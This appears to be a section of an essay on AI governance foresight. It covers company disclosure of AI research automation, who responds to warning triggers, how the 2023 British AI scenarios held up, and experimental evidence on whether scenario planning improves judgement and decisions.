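With frontier AI, the delay can begin inside the companies. Anthropic's published curve includes internal models from August, September and November 2026 that were still unreleased in early December. 机器之心 reports that the November model is clearly more capable than the company's best public one. Anyone who counted only released models would have been months behind.

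Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of sudden progress. AI companies are best placed to measure it, and would do so much more accurately than outsiders, who have to rely on indirect signs. But each company has reasons to withhold the figures, including competition and the fear of regulation or bad publicity. Their report suggests joint voluntary commitments or information-sharing agreements arranged by governments.

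If a company normally publishes its figures, a failure to publish can be informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company releases its figures in 90% of the quarters in which they are reassuring and 30% of those in which they are worrying. If both cases are equally likely at the outset, a quarter without figures raises the probability that they are worrying from 50% to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 88%. This inference works only once there is a regular schedule, which is a good reason to make companies publish on fixed dates while the figures are still harmless.

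### Who acts on a trigger

Policymakers may fail to respond even when they have good information. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues that American policymakers could foresee many of the trends behind events such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those trends might take. Each trigger therefore needs a person responsible for responding, a deadline and a plan written in advance.

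An indicator's owner should not be the body whose conduct it measures. A regulator that has missed three reviews is unlikely to draw attention to that. An audit office could publish the figures and a parliamentary committee could be responsible for responding, since both have some independence from the regulator and the firms.

Governments may not be able to respond fast enough alone. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on interviews and five tabletop exercises to examine what businesses and civil society groups can do, partly because private firms control most frontier research. For example, an insurer could write a trigger into its policies that raises a hospital's premium when the hospital's AI supplier stops publishing test results. This requires no new law, but it would protect only the people whose losses the insurer covers.

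The government can also decide in advance what happens if signs of hardening appear and nobody acts. Parliament could provide that after two renewals without a published review, the hospital exemption ends in six months unless members vote to keep it. Hospitals would then follow the ordinary safety rules. This comes close to the automatic trip wire that Sarma and colleagues warn against, but parliament could still overrule it. The companies that benefit from the exemption would have to win a public vote in parliament to keep it, whereas under the old arrangement it could continue because others were too busy to challenge it.

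## Whether scenario work improves judgement

Writing scenarios and watching indicators takes a lot of time. Supporters justify it by claiming that the scenarios include what later happens, that working with them improves people's judgement, and that they lead to better decisions. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a scenario can describe what later happens without improving anyone's judgement, and people whose judgement does improve may still make poor decisions.

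### The 2023 British scenarios three years on

The Government Office for Science produced its first set quickly, for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and warned that parts of it might soon become dated. It scored five futures for 2030 from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Uncertainty | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
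|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation between countries | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The 2026 edition from the Government Office for Science reports that leading models could complete software tasks of about four minutes on their own in March 2024, and tasks of 12 hours by February 2026, both with a success rate of around 50%. It also reports that the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. AI Disappoints, the scenario in which progress is slower than many expected and investors look elsewhere, has therefore matched events least well so far, although the scenarios describe 2030 and investors could still lose patience.

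The 2023 report predicted that a few large companies would dominate frontier AI for some years, and it raised the possibility that highly capable open models would also emerge. Both of these general expectations have held up well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system trained for a fraction of what Western competitors spent, and China has since become the leader in open-weight models. None of the report's five scenarios describes this combination of dominant companies and capable open models, because access is scored either 1 or 5 in each.

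For the new edition, the office rewrote all the evidence behind its critical uncertainties but kept most of the uncertainties themselves. This counts only slightly in the method's favour, because headings as broad as "capability" and "geopolitics" were very unlikely to go out of date in three years.

The office also expects the real future to include elements of every scenario, which makes the set very hard to prove wrong. Scoring five axes from 1 to 5 allows 5<sup>5</sup> = 3,125 combinations. If the set counts as right when one scenario comes within a point of the outcome on every axis, the five scenarios cover 430 combinations, or 14%. If each axis may match a different scenario, they cover 2,000, or 64%. *AI 2027* was easier to prove wrong, because it contained dated figures that its authors could grade.

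Planners reply that scenarios are meant to prepare people and should not be judged as forecasts. That is fair, but how well scenarios prepare people also depends on which futures they describe. An official who rehearsed only with the 2023 set had no practice with a world in which a few companies lead and strong open models follow close behind.

### An atomic bomb in the early 1930s

Some of the changes between the two editions were political. The United States, for example, moved from a policy that prioritised safety to one that prioritised growth. *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (Virmajoki and Laakkonen, 2024) argues that scenario writers should vary the surrounding society along with the technology, and uses the history of the atomic bomb to show why.

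The physicist Leo Szilard proposed the nuclear chain reaction in the mid-1930s and filed a patent in 1934. He offered the patent to the British government to keep it secret, but the War Office turned him down. Chemists in Germany discovered fission in December 1938, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in August 1939, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The weapon arrived at the end of a world war, just as two blocs were dividing Europe, and an arms race followed.

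Virmajoki and Laakkonen then imagine that the physics behind the bomb had been worked out earlier, in the early 1930s. Governments were struggling with the Great Depression, Hitler was rearming Germany, Japan wanted an empire in Asia, and the League of Nations could not restrain anyone. The bomb might have led to short and devastating wars, or it might have frightened governments into a new kind of diplomacy. They don't claim to know which. They conclude that nobody in 1930 could have predicted what the bomb would do to the world from a list of its technical properties, because that depended on when it arrived and who was in power.

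They therefore recommend two sets of scenarios, one for AI and one for the setting in which people will use it, which can range from a single organisation to the whole world. Planners then "inject" each AI scenario into each setting. With three of each, a ministry would have nine cases. The same medical AI might face a well-funded regulator in one case and, in another, a regulator that has just lost half its inspectors during a debt crisis. The British scenarios do part of this by varying cooperation between countries, but they have no axis for a recession or a political upheaval that AI did not cause.

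One objection is that the argument piles speculation on speculation, because nobody can check a history that never happened. Virmajoki and Laakkonen concede that it is hard to tell plausible alternatives from far-fetched ones, but consider the problem manageable if people construct the alternatives carefully. Their own example, in which the atomic bomb arrives in the early 1930s, shows how difficult careful construction is. The United States built the bomb with an enormous wartime budget that no Depression government would have approved easily, so moving it to the early 1930s means changing the politics as well. This makes the alternative history less believable, but it supports the main point that technology and society do not develop separately.

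Some experts will resist scenario exercises, however good they are. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow found that professional observers of world politics were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way if they had strong theoretical commitments and preferred definite explanations.

### When a longer story seems likelier

Some results from psychology count against the second claim, that scenarios improve judgement. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The two events together cannot be more likely than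 the suspension alone, because every case of invasion and suspension is also a case of suspension. Yet the typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion.

Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. A group of 245 students made the same mistake when they judged the risk of a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. They put the risk at 2.2% for a flood anywhere in North America, but at 3.1% for a flood caused by an earthquake in California. In both experiments, the added event supplied a cause, which made the outcome easier to believe.

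Perhaps the people who saw the short version took it to mean a suspension without an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman checked for this kind of misreading with a question about the tennis champion Björn Borg. Of 93 people, 72% thought him more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set. A different group then marked which match results fitted each statement, and almost all of them correctly took losing the first set to include matches that Borg went on to win.

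Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome is feasible, but warned against using them as the main tool for judging probability. Most planners agree, and many refuse to attach probabilities at all. But a minister who has just read a vivid scenario will form some idea of its likelihood, even if the planners gave no number.

Stories also make it easy to overlook failures that could happen in many different ways, which matters a great deal for judging entrenchment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that any one of ten independent events would end a regime, and that each has a 7% chance of occurring in the next decade. Each event is so unlikely that nobody may write a scenario about it, but the regime has a 1 − 0.93<sup>10</sup> = 52% chance of ending. Readers could easily find a smooth story of how the regime survives more convincing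 than this calculation.

The way planners ask the question can reduce the error considerably. In another experiment, students estimated how many men in a health survey had suffered a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had suffered one. The table shows how many gave the second, narrower group the higher figure:

| How the researchers asked | Share who made the error |
|---|---|
| In percentages | 65% |
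| In percentages, after estimating the share of men over 55 | 31% |
| In numbers of men out of 100 | 25% |
| In numbers out of 100, after estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

A planner could apply this by asking a panel to imagine 100 countries with the same AI rules and estimate how many would still have those rules in force after 20 years.

### Probabilities that add up to 158%

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried scenario exercises on political experts, as Econlib (2006) recounts. The experts imagined various futures for the Japanese economy and ways Canada might break up. Before the exercise, their probabilities for all possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada totalled 158%. The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they raised their estimates for events that did not happen.

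Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better. In this case the foxes did worst, especially those who specialised in the country concerned. The foxes could think of a plausible route to almost any outcome, while the hedgehogs dismissed strange outcomes without considering them.

Scaling the numbers back to 100% would not undo the damage, as an invented example shows:

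| Outcome | Before the exercise | After the exercise | After, scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays as it is | 60% | 70% | 44% |
| Quebec gains much more autonomy | 30% | 50% | 32% |
| Canada breaks up | 10% | 38% | 24% |

The break-up has become more than twice as likely as before, although the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

Quebec voted against sovereignty in 1995 by only about one percentage point, so the experts were not foolish to give a break-up a fairly high probability, even though Canada stayed together. But no result of the vote could have justified probabilities that added up to 158%.

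Better scenario training may avoid the problem. *Better forecasting*, by Collins, describes a project that trained forecasters for less than an hour a year, either in probabilistic reasoning or in scenario development. The scenario course covered drivers, assumptions, and best and worst cases, and it taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100%. Collins considers the training a rare case where teaching people about their biases improved their performance. But it prepared them for forecasting questions, which are much narrower than the future of a governance regime.

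### Experiments on scenario planning itself

Few researchers have tested scenario planning directly. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments, all with students. In Schoemaker (1993), business students became less confident after using scenarios, giving wider ranges around their forecasts. In Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), psychology students became more confident than a control group about matters such as Chicago's murder rate decades ahead. Meissner and Wulf (2013) reported that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Their students also rated their own decisions as better.

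Phadnis and colleagues worked instead with experts whose advice American transport agencies intended to use. The experts judged investments such as ports and railway lines over a 30-year horizon, once before a one-day workshop and again after considering three or four scenarios:

| Host of the workshop | Judgements compared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A state transport department | 343 | 55% of judgements changed, but overall confidence did not |
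| An ocean port | 285 | 69% changed, while average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4% |
| A federal transport agency | 351 | Support for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50% |

Scenarios changed many opinions without making the experts more or less confident on average. In the morning, each expert worked with one scenario, which the researchers had assigned largely at random. At the port, when experts changed their opinion of an investment that was useful in their scenario, 63% of the changes were towards a more favourable view, compared with 47% of all changes. Experts who had been completely certain at the start changed their minds about half as often as the others.

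This result shows planners that people take scenarios seriously, but also that someone who sees only one will lean towards whatever works in it. The effect may look stronger than it was, because the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful in a scenario.

The shift towards flexible strategies is more encouraging for anyone worried about entrenchment, since a flexible strategy is usually easier to reverse. However, half of the recommendations still favoured the least flexible option, and choosing flexibility is not always wise. The 351 judgements also came from only 27 people, so they are weaker evidence than 351 independent judgements would be. None of the workshops had a control group, so a day of discussion about ports without scenarios might have changed as many minds.

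*The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues, 2023) raises another doubt, about how scenarios work. Schoemaker had suggested that they work through the conjunction fallacy: a detailed story makes a neglected outcome seem more likely, which corrects people's overconfidence in the outcome they usually expect. Phadnis and colleagues did not find this effect, and neither did Derbyshire and colleagues in their own experiment. Nobody has yet shown how scenarios improve judgement, if they do.

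Some scholars object to such experiments in principle. The management theorist Henry Mintzberg argued that a laboratory removes the complexity that shapes an organisation's decisions. Derbyshire and colleagues reply that doctors test a drug on its own even if it works best alongside other treatments. They propose combining experiments, which can show whether a change happens, with case studies, which can show how. Ideally, researchers would run the same test on real scenario exercises in several companies, but no study has yet met the highest standard, which is to both choose and assign participants at random.

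### Little evidence about decisions

The literature on scenarios is large enough to have a review of reviews, Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette's *Types of scenario planning and their effectiveness* (2023, cited in *Scenario Planning in Organization*), but it rests on rather little testing. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, observe that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, but rarely offers robust evidence. Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, likewise found that the literature had high practical relevance but low rigour.

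It is also hard to combine the results of different studies. Derbyshire and colleagues cite a count of 23 distinct ways to build scenarios, so two studies of "scenario planning" may have tested quite different activities. To address this, *Scenario planning for climate adaptation and management* (2024) draws together four systematic reviews and proposes a more standard method.

The evidence is thinnest for the third claim, that decisions improve. A 2001 field study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger firms may be more likely to use it. According to Oliver (2023), the evidence that organisations carry scenario work through into strategy is tenuous. Lempert, Hallsworth and colleagues reviewed 52 evaluative studies for the European Environment Agency in *Looking back on looking forward*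 and found little research on whether scenarios influence public policy at all.

Supporters can point to individual successes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how a scenario led a company's management to invest in retail locations, though it treats such stories as anecdotes. The Government Office for Science reports that its AI scenarios are in regular demand and that departments across the British government have used them. Demand shows that officials find the scenarios helpful, but a department can hold a workshop and then adopt the policy it had already drafted. To show that the workshop affected the policy, the department would have to publish its pre-workshop draft alongside the final version and explain the differences.

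Even if scenario work clearly changes judgement, the change might be for the worse. Wright, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Scenario Planning and Foresight*, warn that foresight tools can narrow what managers anticipate as well as broaden it. Defenders of scenario work are right that a single outcome proves little, because a good decision can still turn out badly. They could answer critics better by recording many decisions than by repeating the story of Shell and the oil crisis.

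### Decades of waiting

Scenarios about entrenchment are harder to check than most, because the outcome is whether a regime lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one panel thinks a regime has a 2% chance of ending each year and another panel thinks 4%. The first panel is describing a regime that will probably last about 34 years, and the second one that will probably last about 17. The table shows how far the regime's survival would change the mind of an observer who began by finding the panels equally credible:

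| Years the regime has lasted | Chance of this if the first panel is right | Chance of this if the second panel is right | Confidence in the first panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 66% | 55% |
| 30 | 55% | 29% | 65% |

After 30 years, most of the people who wrote the scenario will have retired, and the observer will still be far from certain.

Watching many regimes is a faster test. Among 50 similar statutes, about 41 should survive the first ten years if the first panel is right and about 33 if the second is. American states may eventually provide something like this test for AI laws. But states copy one another, and one federal law could replace all their statutes at once, so 50 statutes would give much less evidence than 50 independent cases.

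Planners can also test the steps in a scenario before its ending is due. If a scenario assumes that switching costs will double in three years, an auditor can check at that point whether they have. If they have not, the planners have an early reason to revise the scenario, although a correct step does not guarantee the ending.

### Scenarios that change what they describe

A published scenario can also help cause the future it describes. In the earlier example of two states choosing between racing and holding back, holding back was better only if a state thought its rival was more than 50% likely to do the same. If both governments start at 60% and a gripping account of an arms race lowers their estimates to 40%, racing becomes the better choice for each. The scenario would then appear to have been right, although neither state would have raced without it.

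People who benefit from a regime may use this effect deliberately. A company that describes its own standard as the inevitable future encourages customers to adopt it early and opponents to give up. Derbyshire and colleagues describe a similar interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when bank leaders gained from the belief that bundles of debt carried little risk. Readers should therefore ask who paid for a scenario and what its authors would gain if everyone believed it.

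Other scenarios help prevent what they describe, often on purpose. In 1991 and 1992, a group of South Africans from opposing political camps wrote four scenarios for their country at Mont Fleur, near Stellenbosch. In one, called Icarus, a popular new government spends far too much and the economy crashes. Two participants, Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, later became finance minister and governor of the central bank, and the governments after 1994 were fairly careful with public money. Icarus is one of the better candidates for a scenario that changed policy, but nervous investors and inherited debts might have made any government careful, so nobody can tell how much Icarus contributed.

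The five British AI scenarios of 2023 have the same difficulty. They leave out British policy, which the Government Office for Science hoped would lead to a better future than any of them. If Britain in 2030 is better off than in all five, the scenarios may have helped, or they may have been too gloomy.

Planners can make the two explanations easier to separate by writing down, before publication, what they expect if nobody responds, which decisions could change that, and who would have to take them. An auditor can later check whether those people took the decisions, whether their papers mention the scenario, and whether events changed course before or after they acted. For local rules, a government could also give the scenarios to a random half of its councils first, then compare the AI contracts the two halves sign over the following year.
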